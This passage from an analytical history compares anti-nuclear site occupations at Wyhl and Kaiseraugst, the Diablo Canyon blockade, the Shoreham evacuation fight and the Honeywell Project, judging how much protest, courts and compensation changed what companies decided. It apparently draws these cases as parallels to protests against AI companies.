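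According to the timeline in Schmidt (2015), in *40 Jahre Platzbesetzung*, the village sold the land on 11 February and KWS started work on the 17th. *The New Watch on the Rhine* (2013) recounts that some 300 local people walked onto the site the next morning. Police cleared them off with water cannon on 20 February. On the 23rd about 25,000 people came to a demonstration and retook the site, and the police did not return.

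The occupiers knew that the tactic could work. People from both banks of the Rhine had been occupying the site of a planned lead factory at Marckolsheim, on the French side, since the previous autumn, and on 25 February the French government forbade the German company behind it to build. Rawlinson's Quaker pamphlet *Communities of Resistance* treats the protests against the lead factory and at Wyhl as one cross-border campaign.

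The second occupation at Wyhl lasted eight and a half months, until 7 November 1975, and a smaller group kept watch in the forest until about April 1976. These dates come from the Landesarchiv Baden-Württemberg's *Bauplatzbesetzung, Verhandlungen, Offenburger Vereinbarung, weitere Gespräche*, the catalogue entry for a collection of papers on the dispute. The entry also lists a visit to the occupiers by members of parliament from the governing Christian Democrats, and a time when Badenwerk cut off the area's power during an international football match.

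The occupation ended in negotiation. Under the Offenburg agreement of 31 January 1976, KWS held off building while experts prepared new studies, and the authorities and the company dropped their claims against the occupiers. By then the courts had become involved:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Freiburg administrative court | Halts construction for the time being |
| October 1975 | State's higher administrative court, Mannheim | Lifts the halt |
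| March 1977 | Freiburg administrative court | Annuls the permit, because the design had no shield against a bursting reactor vessel |
| March 1982 | State's higher administrative court, Mannheim | Restores the permit |
| December 1985 | Federal Administrative Court | Upholds the permit |

For most of the time that protesters held the site, a court order also barred KWS from building. The occupation was the only obstacle for about a month in the spring of 1975 and a few weeks in the autumn. Those weeks may still have mattered a great deal, because without the occupiers KWS would have cleared the wood and begun pouring foundations before any judge had ruled. The sight of 25,000 people may also have made the Freiburg judges more careful, though nobody can show that it did.

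The Mannheim court cleared the way for construction in 1982, but by then the plant's opponents had delayed it by seven years. In 1975 the state's premier, Hans Filbinger, had warned that without Wyhl the lights would start going out by the end of the decade, but they did not. In 1983 his successor, Lothar Späth, announced that the state would not need the plant for another ten years, and the utilities never revived it.

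A government that partly owned the utility thus dropped a plant it had licensed. That makes Wyhl an awkward example of protest against a company, because the protesters had to change politicians' minds. ECOtrinova's *Gemeinsame Erklärung 50 Jahre Beginn Bauplatzbesetzung Atomkraftwerk Wyhl*, an anniversary statement by participants, credits citizens' groups with preventing 14 reactors in the region. Slower growth in electricity demand would probably have stopped some of those 14 anyway, as it did many American reactors.

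### Kaiseraugst

Motor-Columbus, a Swiss firm that planned and financed power stations, presented its plan for a reactor at Kaiseraugst in 1966, and the public responded very favourably. The village of about 1,000 inhabitants voted in 1969 to rezone the land. Opposition grew in the following years, above all in Basel, a few kilometres downstream.

In December 1973 protesters held a sit-in at the Kaiseraugst site, with hay bales for seats around a fire, and dozens of sympathisers a day brought them food and drink (Swiss National Museum, *Opposition to Kaiseraugst nuclear power plant*, 2024). Motor-Columbus's staff considered putting up a fence, but the project's directors never discussed the sit-in. That winter the directors committed themselves to spending 200 million francs, although they had no nuclear construction permit. Kupper (2003), whose history *Atomenergie und gespaltene Gesellschaft*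 is based on the company's board minutes and federal files, thinks business reasoning can't explain this. He suggests that after years of delay the managers could not bear to wait any longer.

The federal safety office had five employees in the spring of 1974, and its head thought he needed 30 to 40 more to review all the reactors then planned. Two other plants, Gösgen and Leibstadt, were ahead of Kaiseraugst in the queue. In September 1974 the energy minister, Willi Ritschard, told the company formed to build the plant, Kernkraftwerk Kaiseraugst AG (KWK), to expect a first permit in March 1976 at the earliest, a year and a half later than it wanted. KWK kept its suppliers working anyway and scheduled the excavation for 1975.

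Protesters occupied the Kaiseraugst site at the beginning of April 1975 and stayed for about eleven weeks. According to Häni's dissertation on the occupation, opponents had by then exhausted every legal means of objecting. Supporters came from all over north-western Switzerland, and parties from the far left to the centre backed the occupation.

To get the occupiers to leave, KWK promised to suspend work until the federal government had talked to the plant's opponents. This was a small concession. When the suspension was about to expire that autumn, the company's directors wondered how they could object to extending it, since they couldn't build before the summer of 1977 anyway for lack of a permit. They decided to make no further concessions. The government held two rounds of talks with the opponents in 1975 and agreed to commission several studies, including one of the plant's effect on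 the local climate.

The occupation did more damage through investors and banks. KWK had raised 240 million francs in five bond issues since March 1974. It cancelled a sixth, planned for June 1975, because it feared the occupation had unsettled investors, and it never issued another. Early in 1977 the big Swiss banks refused further credit unless the firms that owned KWK guaranteed its debts. This is clearer evidence of pressure through investors than anything at Seabrook, although KWK also needed less money once work had stopped.

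In the autumn of 1976 the head of the safety office, Peter Courvoisier, complained to Ritschard that his staff could no longer set their own standards, and that outside attacks took up their time without making reactors much safer. By then the government had postponed the permit to the autumn of 1977. In early 1977 Ritschard indicated that he would issue no permits until parliament had revised the atomic energy law. Some of this delay would have happened without the protests, because the office was short of staff before the occupation and its reviews of other plants were taking longer than planned.

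Fear of the opposition limited KWK's choice of design. In March 1976 its directors considered replacing their design with a copy of the Gösgen plant, which already had its permits. They agreed that the copy would be technically better and quicker to build, but they kept their own design. Changing suppliers would have been expensive, but the directors decided mainly on the grounds that KWK would have had to apply to the village for a building permit again, and they thought another local fight might kill the project.

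In one respect the occupation made it harder for KWK to give in. Its chairman, Michael Kohn, told the government in July 1975 that abandoning Kaiseraugst would set off a "domino" effect on other projects, including some unrelated to nuclear power. Many conservatives thought the rule of law was now at stake. Courvoisier, who found the project a burden, wrote that September that he assumed the opponents' "counterproductive" action meant the country would have to build the plant for reasons of state. The occupation raised the concession cost, because yielding now meant rewarding people who had broken the law.

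### Thirteen years to give up

By 1978 some of KWK's directors had lost confidence in the plant. Swiss electricity consumption had fallen in 1975 for the first time since 1949, then grew more slowly than in the 1960s. In July 1978 Charles Chevrier, who represented the French state utility EdF on the board, said the partners would probably have to abandon the project by the end of the year. In September managers calculated that abandoning it would cost 714 million francs, while finishing the plant would bring its total cost to 3.2 billion. They still argued against withdrawing voluntarily, partly because it would weaken KWK's claim to compensation.

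Talks about an exit failed between 1979 and 1981. KWK wanted compensation and approval for a substitute plant at Graben, in the canton of Bern. The government replied that it had no legal power to pay. Kupper puts most of the blame on the government, because its refusal left KWK to choose between total defeat and carrying on, which seemed the lesser evil.

The project recovered for a time. The government approved it in principle in 1981, parliament agreed in 1985, and in April of that year one director thought its chances were the best in ten years. Kupper doubts that the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 decided the outcome, because Basel had never stopped opposing the plant. He thinks it only shortened KWK's ordeal. His argument is plausible, though any claim about what would have happened without Chernobyl is partly guesswork.

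The move to end the project came from its own supporters. On 2 March 1988 politicians from the right-of-centre governing parties asked the government to negotiate an agreement under which KWK would give up the plant in return for compensation. Their leading spokesman, Christoph Blocher, sat on the board of Motor-Columbus. The government and KWK settled on 350 million francs that September.

### What the payment shows about the cost of conceding

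The Swiss Parliament's *Nichtrealisierung des Kernkraftwerkes Kaiseraugst. Vereinbarung* (1988), the record of the upper house's debate, puts KWK's loss at 1,302 million francs after the sale of its land and fuel. The payment covered about 27 percent of this, leaving the owners to bear about 950 million francs.

The 350 million was far less than the 1.3 billion KWK had already spent or committed, but the company would lose that whole amount unless the plant one day produced electricity. By 1988 its directors saw almost no chance of that, so conceding cost very little more, and the 350 million was a gain. One director called the offer the only way of coming out of the affair tolerably well. Kupper thinks KWK would probably have had to accept a much smaller sum.

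The hope of compensation also kept the project going. In 1978, when giving up would have cost 714 million francs, a company that expected nothing from the state might have abandoned the project. KWK had a reason to keep insisting that it meant to build, because it could hardly claim compensation if it withdrew voluntarily. The prospect of compensation thus made the final concession cheaper but delayed it by ten years, during which the loss nearly doubled.

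Parliament knew that it was making an exception. Swiss law provided compensation only if the authorities revoked a permit, which they had not done. The upper house's rapporteur said that companies must normally bear the loss when their projects fail because of public resistance, and he did not want to set a precedent. Thomas Onken, another member of the upper house, argued that the plant was failing for economic reasons, because its design was outdated and its electricity would have been unaffordable. He objected that everyone would have to pay, including the people who had warned against the plant. In the lower house, one member moved to cut the compensation to a symbolic single franc (Swiss Parliament 1989). Parliament approved the payment by 33 votes to 0 in the upper house and 105 to 29 in the lower. The payment did set a precedent, and in 1996 the federal government paid 227 million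 francs to the owners of the Graben project, which had never received even the approval in principle that Kaiseraugst had.

PSNH had no such option, because no government offered to share the loss if it cancelled Seabrook. If somebody had offered in 1980 to pay PSNH a quarter of its investment, the company might have stopped construction, though its managers gave little sign of wanting to.

### What Seabrook lacked

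The European occupations differed from Seabrook most obviously in how long they lasted. Protesters held Wyhl for eight and a half months and Kaiseraugst for eleven weeks, while at Seabrook in 1977 the police began making arrests on the second day. A long occupation gives a government time to decide it would rather negotiate than send in the police again, and both European occupations ended in talks. The Seabrook arrests led to a bail dispute, which brought the occupiers publicity but no negotiations with anyone who could stop the plant.

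Local support made the long occupations possible, and it came from the surrounding region rather than the host villages. Farmers, winegrowers and townspeople lived close enough to take turns on the site and go home to work. Wyhl itself voted to sell the land for its plant and Kaiseraugst voted to rezone its site, whereas the town of Seabrook voted against its plant. The elected governments of Basel's two cantons, Basel-Stadt and Basel-Landschaft, gave the Kaiseraugst campaign political weight by opposing the plant, although the canton of Aargau, where the site lay, supported the plant throughout. Officials opposed the Seabrook plant too, but the most important of them, Governor Dukakis, acted only when the first reactor was finished.

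Courts helped the protesters at Wyhl but hardly at all at Kaiseraugst, where the occupation began only after the legal objections had failed. The Freiburg court's 1977 ruling on Wyhl stood for five years. The 1978 American ruling on Seabrook's cooling tunnels stopped work for less than three weeks, though American judges were not obviously more timid than German ones.

The remaining factor is how much the companies had already spent. At Wyhl the protesters arrived a day after construction started and a week after KWS bought the land, so the company had put little into the site itself. At Kaiseraugst, KWK had spent 320 million francs by the end of 1975, or about $120 million at the exchange rate of the time. That was more than half of what PSNH had put into Seabrook's first reactor by the spring of 1979. KWK also kept incurring costs after the occupation, much as PSNH later did, and about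 three-quarters of its eventual loss dates from that period.

The difference was that PSNH spent most of its money on concrete and steel, while KWK paid for designs, contracts and components. Every dollar PSNH spent reduced the amount still needed to finish. KWK's purchases went out of date while it waited, and in the mid-1980s it had to invite suppliers to bid again. In 1978 finishing Kaiseraugst would still have cost 2.5 billion francs more than abandoning it. Early protest therefore seems to work less by saving the company money than by keeping it from reaching the stage at which finishing is cheaper than stopping. It does so only if something else, such as a court or a slow regulator, keeps construction from starting after the protesters leave.

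### Kitschelt's comparison of four countries

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the antinuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. People in all four countries had similar worries about similar reactors, yet the movements used different tactics and got different results. Kitschelt argued that two features of a country's political structure explain much of the difference.

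One factor is how easily new demands enter the political system, which depends on things such as the number of parties, the independence of the legislature and officials' willingness to consult outsiders. The other is how well the government can carry out its decisions. A government is strong in this sense if power is centralised, it controls the industry concerned and courts seldom interfere.

| | Strong at carrying out policy | Weak at carrying out policy |
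|---|---|---|
| **Open to new demands** | Sweden | United States |
| **Closed to new demands** | France | West Germany |

Kitschelt expected movements in open political systems to work mainly through elections, lobbying and lawsuits, and those in closed systems to turn to confrontation. An open, strong state can change its policy in response to a movement, as Sweden partly did. France could ignore its protesters and build reactors. In the United States and West Germany, neither side could win outright, so opponents delayed reactors and made them more expensive but did not get either government to give up nuclear power.

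Wyhl fits this scheme well. After hearings gave them no real influence, opponents occupied the site, and an independent court then held up construction for years. Seabrook fits less well. Lawsuits did delay the plant, as Kitschelt would expect, but the Clamshell Alliance turned to confrontation even though he classed the United States as open. Some of the group's founders had lost faith in the hearings and may have seen the system as closed.

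A more serious problem is that a country's institutions are the same for all its reactors. West Germany had the same parties and courts at Wyhl as at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, where it finished the reactor despite years of large and sometimes violent protests. Switzerland, which Kitschelt did not study, completed Gösgen and Leibstadt while Kaiseraugst was stalled. Kitschelt could fairly answer that he set out to explain differences between countries rather than between plants, but his scheme offers little help to a company or protest group that wants to know about its own plant.

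A later study supports part of his argument and adds to it. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb examined 18 industrial democracies in the years before Chernobyl. He found that institutions affected what antinuclear movements achieved, but so did public opinion, conflict within the political elite and how attainable the movement's goal was. Which of these mattered most depended on the goal. Conflict within the elite helps explain the timing at Kaiseraugst. Switzerland's institutions barely changed between 1981, when talks on giving up the plant failed, and 1988, when they succeeded within months, but in that time the parties that had defended the plant decided they would rather pay to be rid of it.

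## Diablo Canyon and Shoreham: mass arrests with opposite outcomes

Two US reactor projects also ended differently under the same national institutions. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) built Diablo Canyon on the coast of central California, and the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built Shoreham, 60 miles east of Manhattan. Both companies needed licences from the NRC, and both faced mass civil disobedience. Police made about 1,900 arrests at Diablo Canyon in September 1981, and the plant started up in 1984. They made about 600 at Shoreham in June 1979, and LILCO finished that plant but never ran it commercially.

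### The blockade at Diablo Canyon

When PG&E chose the Diablo Canyon site in the 1960s, people in San Luis Obispo County welcomed the promise of cheap electricity. Many had second thoughts in the 1970s, after an earthquake fault was discovered within three miles of the plant. A local women's group, Mothers for Peace, contested the licence, and in 1977 activists from across the state founded the Abalone Alliance, which, like the Clamshell Alliance, organised itself in affinity groups. The alliance meant to physically stop the plant from starting, according to *Diablo Canyon, California* (Wills 2000).

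It also tried indirect pressure. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, members held a 38-day sit-in at Governor Jerry Brown's office over Rancho Seco, another Californian reactor, which resembled the one that had failed at Three Mile Island. In 1980, 15,000 residents sent their electricity bills to the state's utilities commission in a dispute over Diablo Canyon's state certificate.

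The alliance had announced in February 1979 that it would blockade the plant as soon as the NRC licensed it. On 9 September 1981 an NRC appeals board approved the plant's security plan, and the alliance called in its members. *The Diablo Canyon Blockade 1981* (Young and Evanoff, 1981), written for the alliance's newspaper, reports that PG&E predicted 40,000 to 60,000 blockaders. The county sheriff cited this forecast when he asked for 500 National Guard troops, and Brown, who opposed the plant, sent them. Attendance peaked at about 2,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Diablo Canyon blockade*.

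The blockade began on 15 September. Some people climbed ladders over the main gate, others landed on the beach from rubber rafts, and hundreds hiked through the hills on trails that alliance scouts had cut in the preceding months. Police arrested 565 people on the first day. The longest interruption came on the second morning, when a woman who hadn't planned to take part sat down in front of a bus. The convoy turned round, and 600 workers waited six hours to get in. PG&E had more than 100 other workers eating and sleeping at the plant. By the time the blockade ended on 28 September, police had made 1,901 arrests, a record for an American antinuclear protest, though they arrested some people twice.

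A PG&E spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that the protesters had "absolutely no effect" on preparations for testing. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the figures support him. The blockaders' best morning cost PG&E six hours of work from 600 workers, or about $108,000 at a generous $30 an hour. The plant was still producing nothing, and at 10 percent, interest on the $2.3 billion PG&E had spent on it came to about $630,000 a day, roughly six times as much.

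The blockade also started too early to do what the alliance wanted. NRC commissioners authorised a low-power licence on 21 September, and their staff issued it the next day. Until then PG&E was not allowed to load fuel, so for the first week the protesters were keeping workers away from a reactor that the company could not yet have started.

### The reversed drawings

PG&E didn't load the fuel after 22 September either, because one of its engineers had found a mistake. Each of the two reactor buildings has a ring-shaped space, about 18 feet wide, that contains emergency cooling pipes. Five heavy air coolers also sit in the ring, and their weight largely determines how hard each part of it would shake up and down in an earthquake. The second unit is a mirror image of the first.

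In March 1977 PG&E gave drawings of unit 2 to its earthquake consultants, URS/John A. Blume and Associates. William Dircks, the NRC's executive director, wrote in *Abnormal Occurrence Recommendation* that the consultants knew the drawings showed unit 2 but not that the units were mirror images, so they thought both had the same layout. PG&E then assumed their results were for unit 1 and designed its pipe supports with the coolers' weight in the wrong places. Some supports were too weak and others stronger than necessary, and PG&E later had to modify 31 of them.

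The discovery and the blockade overlapped almost day for day:

| September 1981 | Blockade | PG&E and the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| 15th | First 565 arrests | PG&E awaits its licence |
| 21st | Protesters block the road in three places | Commissioners authorise the licence; a PG&E engineer begins to doubt the drawings |
| 22nd | Arrests reach 1,483 | NRC staff issue the licence |
| 25th | Arrests continue at the gate | Managers hear of the problem, and the consultants confirm it |
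| 26th | The alliance decides to stop | Managers assess the error |
| 27th | About 4,000 local people rally in support | The plant's superintendent tells an NRC inspector and puts off loading fuel |
| 28th | Last arrests | PG&E formally reports the error |

When the alliance decided to end the blockade, apparently no one outside PG&E and its consultants knew about the error. The transcript of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Diablo Canyon* (1981) shows that on 30 September NRC staff told the commissioners that PG&E had decided to delay loading fuel and that the agency had agreed. The alliance's newspaper at the time credited the NRC with stopping the fuel loading, as do some later accounts, including Pacific Standard's *The No Nukes That Turned to Slow Nukes* (2011).

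### Whether the blockade played a part

The engineer was checking unit 2 because a 1979 NRC bulletin had told utilities to compare their pipes as built with the earthquake calculations. The NRC had issued the bulletin after trouble with anchor bolts and applied it to reactors across the country. PG&E had already finished the same review of unit 1 without noticing the mistake. NRC staff admitted that their audits would probably have missed it too, because the audits checked a utility's methods, not whether someone had picked the right drawing. A January 1982 press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past described a keen young engineer who had done more than his job required.

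So the protesters did not find the error, and nothing in the NRC's records suggests that they prompted anyone to look for it. In CounterPunch's *Standing Up to El Diablo* (2003), a former blockader remembers the delay as an indirect result of the protests and says university scientists found the error. He is wrong about the scientists, and little more than the timing supports his claim about the protests.

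If the blockade slowed PG&E by even a few days after 22 September, it may have kept fuel out of the reactor until the error came to light. Any such delay probably made little difference. NRC commissioner Thomas Roberts pointed out that even with fuel loaded, the licence's technical conditions would have kept the reactor shut down until PG&E had dealt with the supports.

It is harder to rule out that the protests influenced the regulator's reaction. The NRC was relaxed at first, and its staff told the commissioners on 30 September that it was too early even to put PG&E's promise not to load fuel into a formal order. In October its inspectors visited PG&E and the consultants and found that the two had exchanged safety calculations informally, with few checks. They also found further errors. For example, the designers had assumed that each air cooler weighed 45,000 pounds, when it weighed 150,000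 (according to Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #100*). On 19 November the commissioners suspended the licence. They wrote in the NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981) that they would not have granted it if they had known in September what they now knew.

Roberts agreed that PG&E should have the design checked again, but he voted against the suspension because the company had already promised in writing to wait and there was no fuel in the reactor. His dissent shows that the majority went further than it had to. The blockade may have contributed to that, since it had drawn reporters from all over the country to the plant. But three of the commissioners had voiced doubts about safety when they authorised the licence, before the error came out, and Victor Gilinsky had called the agency's hearings on plant security "shoddy".

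If the blockade had influenced the commissioners, one would expect their order of 19 November to address security. On the blockade's last morning, 36 people had walked undetected to the fence around the reactor, less than three weeks after the appeals board approved the security plan. But the order dealt only with earthquake design and quality control. It gave Governor Brown and the "Joint Intervenors", the opponents who had fought the licence in hearings, 15 days to comment on the firms that PG&E proposed for the new review. Roberts objected to that as well. The blockaders got no such role, although some people belonged to both groups. In June 1982 the Joint Intervenors asked the NRC to reopen the question of PG&E's quality control, and the agency later agreed.

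The checks took until 1984. By that spring the NRC had received more than 500 allegations of faulty work, some from people who had worked on the plant, and one of its own inspectors, Isa Yin, had criticised the piping design. The agency reinstated the low-power licence with seven conditions. The NRC reported that a review group later concluded that Yin's points required no significant hardware changes. Unit 1 began commercial operation in May 1985 and unit 2 in March 1986.

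Lochbaum puts the extra spending before start-up at $1.6 billion, or roughly $1.5 million a day over about three years. Each day cost more than ten times as much as the six hours lost at the gate. One junior engineer with a set of drawings thus did far more to delay Diablo Canyon than the 1,901 arrests did. Richard Frishman, who defended the blockaders at trial, told Pacific Standard that he liked to think the protests added to the political drive against nuclear power, but did not believe they had directly affected policy.

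### Shoreham and the evacuation of Long Island

LILCO announced Shoreham in 1965 and started building in 1973. Local residents held their first protest in 1976. Around the same time, Nora Bredes and other mothers began raising health concerns at county meetings, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *U.S. anti-nuclear activists and community members force closure of Shoreham*.

The large Shoreham demonstration took place on 3 June 1979, nearly ten weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. An estimated 15,000 people stood in heavy rain on a beach near the plant while others spread blankets over the barbed wire and climbed over the fence to the waiting police. The next day, The Harvard Crimson reported more than 500 arrests, and it later reported that nearly 600 people had been charged with trespass. CounterPunch's *The Battle to Stop the Shoreham Nuclear Plant, Revisited*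 (2019) quotes The New York Times as putting the arrests at more than 600. LILCO lost almost no work because it was a Sunday and only one protester tried to reach the reactor building.

In the following years the plant's opponents concentrated on evacuation. Long Island is narrow, its main roads run west towards New York City, and people living east of Shoreham would have had to drive past the reactor to get away. After the Three Mile Island accident, about 140,000 people left the area, although Pennsylvania's governor had advised only pregnant women and small children nearby to go. Suffolk County's consultants expected that on Long Island, too, many more people would flee than were told to, causing traffic jams well beyond the official ten-mile zone. On 17 February 1983 the county legislature resolved by 15 votes to 1 that no plan could protect residents and that the county would therefore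 not adopt one. The state's new governor, Mario Cuomo, backed the county and refused to let state officials take part in planning without it.

LILCO wrote its own emergency plan, under which its employees would direct traffic. The county replied that only public officials had the power to do that. The NRC allowed low-power tests in 1985, and in 1987 it changed its rules so that it could consider a company's plan when officials would not cooperate. In April 1989 it gave Shoreham a full-power licence, so in the strict legal sense the county and the state had lost.

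By that time they had held the plant up for six years, and LILCO was too weak to use its victory. The company had nearly gone bankrupt in 1984 and had stopped paying dividends to its ordinary shareholders. It depended on the state's Public Service Commission for every rate increase. In 1986 New York also created the Long Island Power Authority, which could seize LILCO's shares and assets and eliminate the company. Fire Island News' *Shoreham 40 Years Later* names Irving Like, who led most of the lawsuits against the plant, as one of the main lawyers behind that threat. LILCO was already negotiating a way out with Cuomo when the licence arrived. It agreed on 19 May 1989 not to operate the plant, according to Stony Brook University Libraries' *Shoreham and Three Mile Island Collection*. It sold the reactor to the new authority for one dollar.

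### Who could refuse, and who did

The 1980 rule on emergency plans applied to both plants, so California and San Luis Obispo County could in principle have boycotted the planning, as New York and Suffolk County did, but they never did. Diablo Canyon stood on a remote headland, where the argument that nobody could get out would have been less convincing. The county drew up an evacuation plan that drew little objection in the end. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘You Learn to Live With It’*, residents later received it printed on the back of a nature calendar.

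Brown opposed the plant as one of several parties at federal hearings, where he could object and comment but not stop anything. He left office in January 1983, a month before Suffolk County's vote showed most clearly what a refusal could do.

Massachusetts used the same tactic against Seabrook, but withholding evacuation plans only delayed the plant. Closing a plant permanently took a government that could both threaten the company and pay it. Governor Dukakis had no say over what PSNH charged its customers, because New Hampshire set the company's rates. In New York, the state government that withheld its cooperation also controlled LILCO's income and could take over the company. And it could offer LILCO a way to recover its money without running the reactor, which Dukakis could not offer PSNH.

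### The part played by Three Mile Island

Both campaigns began before Three Mile Island and grew much larger after it. In 1979 the Abalone Alliance drew 25,000 people to a rally in San Francisco and 40,000 to another in San Luis Obispo. The accident also helped the organisers at Shoreham draw 15,000 people, and nobody can say how many of them would have stood in the rain without it. Since the accident affected opinion on both coasts, it can't by itself explain why one plant opened and the other closed.

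It did, however, give Shoreham's opponents two things that protest had not: a federal rule that made local emergency plans a condition of a licence, and evidence of how people behave when a reactor fails. That evidence mattered more on crowded Long Island than on the empty coast around Diablo Canyon. Without the rule, Suffolk County's vote would have been a protest resolution much like the one the town of Seabrook passed in 1976.

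Protesters can still claim some credit for getting officials to use the rule. About 30 years after the 1979 rally, Bredes told The Suffolk Times that it had "helped to fortify people" and convinced them that the fight was worth taking on. He had gone on to lead the Shoreham Opponents Coalition for ten years and later sat in the county legislature. CounterPunch goes further and calls the 1979 action important both in stopping Shoreham and in preventing LILCO from building seven to eleven reactors on Long Island. Most of those reactors were only ideas, and LILCO had never ordered them, so the claim about preventing them has the same weakness as Wasserman's about the 880 unbuilt ones.

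The smaller claim is more plausible, but more than three and a half years passed between the rally and the county's vote. Meanwhile, opponents went to meetings, filed lawsuits and supported candidates, and the cost of the plant kept rising. People also disliked LILCO for reasons unrelated to radiation, especially after Hurricane Gloria in 1985, when the company took more than a week to restore some customers' power. County legislators would have had to face these voters even if no one had climbed a fence. The rally probably helped by recruiting people who kept up the pressure for years, but the arrests are much harder to connect with the result. Seabrook had more than twice as many arrests in 1977 as Shoreham had in 1979, and Diablo Canyon had three times as many as Shoreham, yet both plants ran.

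### Who paid

Shoreham cost about $5.5 billion. In 1985 the Public Service Commission ruled that LILCO had wasted about $1.4 billion through bad management and could not charge customers for it, so shareholders bore that loss in addition to their lost dividends. The 1989 settlement let the company recover most of the rest from its customers, beginning with rate increases of about 5 percent a year for three years. LILCO had about a million customers, so each owed roughly $4,000, before interest, for a plant that had never served them. Customers continued paying the debt after the Long Island Power Authority took it over in 1998, when it bought LILCO's electricity system.

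In Baron and Diermeier's formula, those payments are the reward r. They were large enough to change LILCO's decision, and far larger than anything the protesters could have offered. Kaiseraugst's owners recovered about 27 percent of their loss, after the Swiss parliament debated the payment in public. LILCO's owners recovered far more, and the money came from electricity bills instead of the state budget, which made the payments easier for politicians to agree to.

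PG&E first budgeted about $300 million for Diablo Canyon but spent $5.52 billion. Before the blockade it had advertised that the plant would save customers $2 billion in its first five years. On 24 September 1981, with protesters still at the gate, it conceded that the plant might cost them money. The state's ratepayer advocates later argued that mismanagement had caused $4.4 billion of the cost and that PG&E should not recover it. In 1988 the utilities commission approved a compromise under which PG&E received a set price for each unit of electricity the plant produced and nothing when it stood idle. LILCO, by contrast, could recover its money only by promising that Shoreham would never run. *The Diablo Canyon Syndrome*, by Three Mile Island Alert, a group critical of nuclear power, maintains that PG&E's customers ended up paying for most of the overrun.

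## Honeywell and General Electric: protests and boycotts against nuclear contractors

Opponents of a reactor could contest its licence, but campaigners against the weapons work of Honeywell and General Electric (GE) had no similar recourse, because the government that might have restrained the companies was also their customer. They had to put pressure on the companies directly, through protests at a headquarters where no weapons were made and boycotts of ordinary products. These campaigns are therefore the closest historical match to a protest outside an AI company. Both companies eventually gave up the businesses that the campaigners had targeted, but denied that the campaigns had influenced the decision.

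### The Honeywell Project

Honeywell, a Minneapolis company best known for its thermostats, was Minnesota's largest military contractor during the Vietnam War and made cluster bombs. Each bomb was a canister that opened in the air and scattered several hundred smaller bombs. These threw out steel balls that tore through people but did little damage to property.

On 8 December 1968, 25 people held the first meeting of the Honeywell Project, according to the St. Louis Park Historical Society's *The Honeywell Project*, which relies largely on the recollections of the group's founder, Marv Davidov. In 1969, Davidov unsuccessfully asked Honeywell's chairman, James Binger, to convert the arms plants to peaceful products without cutting jobs. The group handed leaflets to shareholders at a company meeting and to workers at the weapons plant in the suburb of St. Louis Park. Residents also asked the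 city council to force the plant out by rezoning, but the council would not consider it.

The campaigners then hoped to use the company's annual meeting on 28 April 1970 to force a vote on ending the military contracts. Shareholders can normally vote at such a meeting or give someone else a proxy to vote for them. More than 3,000 people marched to the headquarters, some of them carrying proxies. Binger had limited how many shareholders could come in, and demonstrators broke a glass door. He closed the meeting after 14 minutes, before any vote. The campaigners would probably have lost the vote, but Binger would have had to defend the bombs to investors.

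Davidov's group suspected that FBI informants had encouraged the violence. The FBI had infiltrated the group, and a lawsuit over the spying ended in a $70,000 settlement in 1985. Davidov recalled that Honeywell and the FBI both paid, but *A 40-year fight against cluster bombs offers lessons* (2025), a sympathetic history published by Waging Nonviolence, mentions only the FBI.

The Honeywell Project faded when the Vietnam War ended in 1975. Davidov and others revived it in 1981, by which time Honeywell was also working on nuclear weapons systems. They held weekly vigils until they heard a rumour that the new chairman, Edson Spencer, had said they could stand there "until hell freezes over" if they caused no trouble. On 4 November 1982 they padlocked and barricaded the headquarters doors. The police took more than 20 hours to arrive and then arrested 36 people. On 24 October 1983 thousands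 came, and police arrested 577. One participant, Larry Dunham, told Waging Nonviolence that the crowd kept the building closed for "a good 12 hours" and that one aim was to overload the courts. Police made about 2,200 arrests between 1982 and 1989. Of 85 criminal trials, 67 ended in acquittal.

Honeywell made its weapons mainly in the suburbs of St. Louis Park and Hopkins, but the protesters usually went to its headquarters. A blockade therefore kept office staff out for a day but left the production lines running. After the annual meeting of April 1986, Spencer said that 18 years of protest had not affected the company's business decisions (Schroeder, 1986, *Honeywell annual meeting takes place, Marv Davidov and other protestors speak*, Minnesota Public Radio). He had reason to say this even if it were false, but the latest results made it believable. Aerospace and defence brought in 27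 percent of Honeywell's earnings and had improved in a quarter when total earnings fell by 43 percent. In Luders's terms, Honeywell faced a high concession cost and a low disruption cost.

### Why Honeywell gave up its weapons business

Over the next three years, Honeywell came to have less to lose by conceding to the protesters. Simley writes in *Alliant Techsystems, Inc*, a history of the business that Honeywell later spun off, that cost overruns caused heavy losses in the defence operations in 1986 and 1988. James Renier, the new chief executive, decided that the company should depend less on the Pentagon. In 1988 he put four military suppliers up for sale but kept military avionics, where he thought Honeywell was stronger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Honeywell's W. Covina Unit Among 4 on Block*.

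In July 1989 Honeywell announced that it would cut 4,000 jobs, buy back shares and gradually reduce its weapons business, which made up about a fifth of its sales. It expected no growth in defence. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Honeywell Steers Course Away From Weapons* thought the company was also responding to investors who had threatened to seek control unless its managers raised the share price. The shares rose about 4.5 percent that day.

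No other company made an acceptable bid for the main weapons division, so Honeywell spun it off to its shareholders. In October 1990 they received one share in a new company, Alliant Techsystems, for every four Honeywell shares they held, so the weapons business initially had the same owners in the same proportions. Alliant started with 8,300 employees and was the Pentagon's 17th-largest contractor.

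Davidov considered the Honeywell Project a major factor in the decision, but the company denied this. The timing supports Honeywell's account, since it kept the business through the mass arrests of 1983 and gave it up after the losses, when the Cold War was easing and investors were demanding a higher share price. The protests may still have made Renier more willing to give up a division that had become an embarrassment.

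The protests also influenced some employees. Bill Weinstein, who wrote marketing copy for Honeywell, quit in 1984 and wrote to the campaigners that their protests were the reason. He added that others had left for the same reason and that everyone he had talked to at the company found the weapons work "sordid". Mark Paquette, an engineer on a nuclear missile system, quit and joined the protests. But Honeywell employed about 78,000 people at the end of the 1980s, and there is no sign that it struggled to replace those who left.

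### Three engineers leave General Electric

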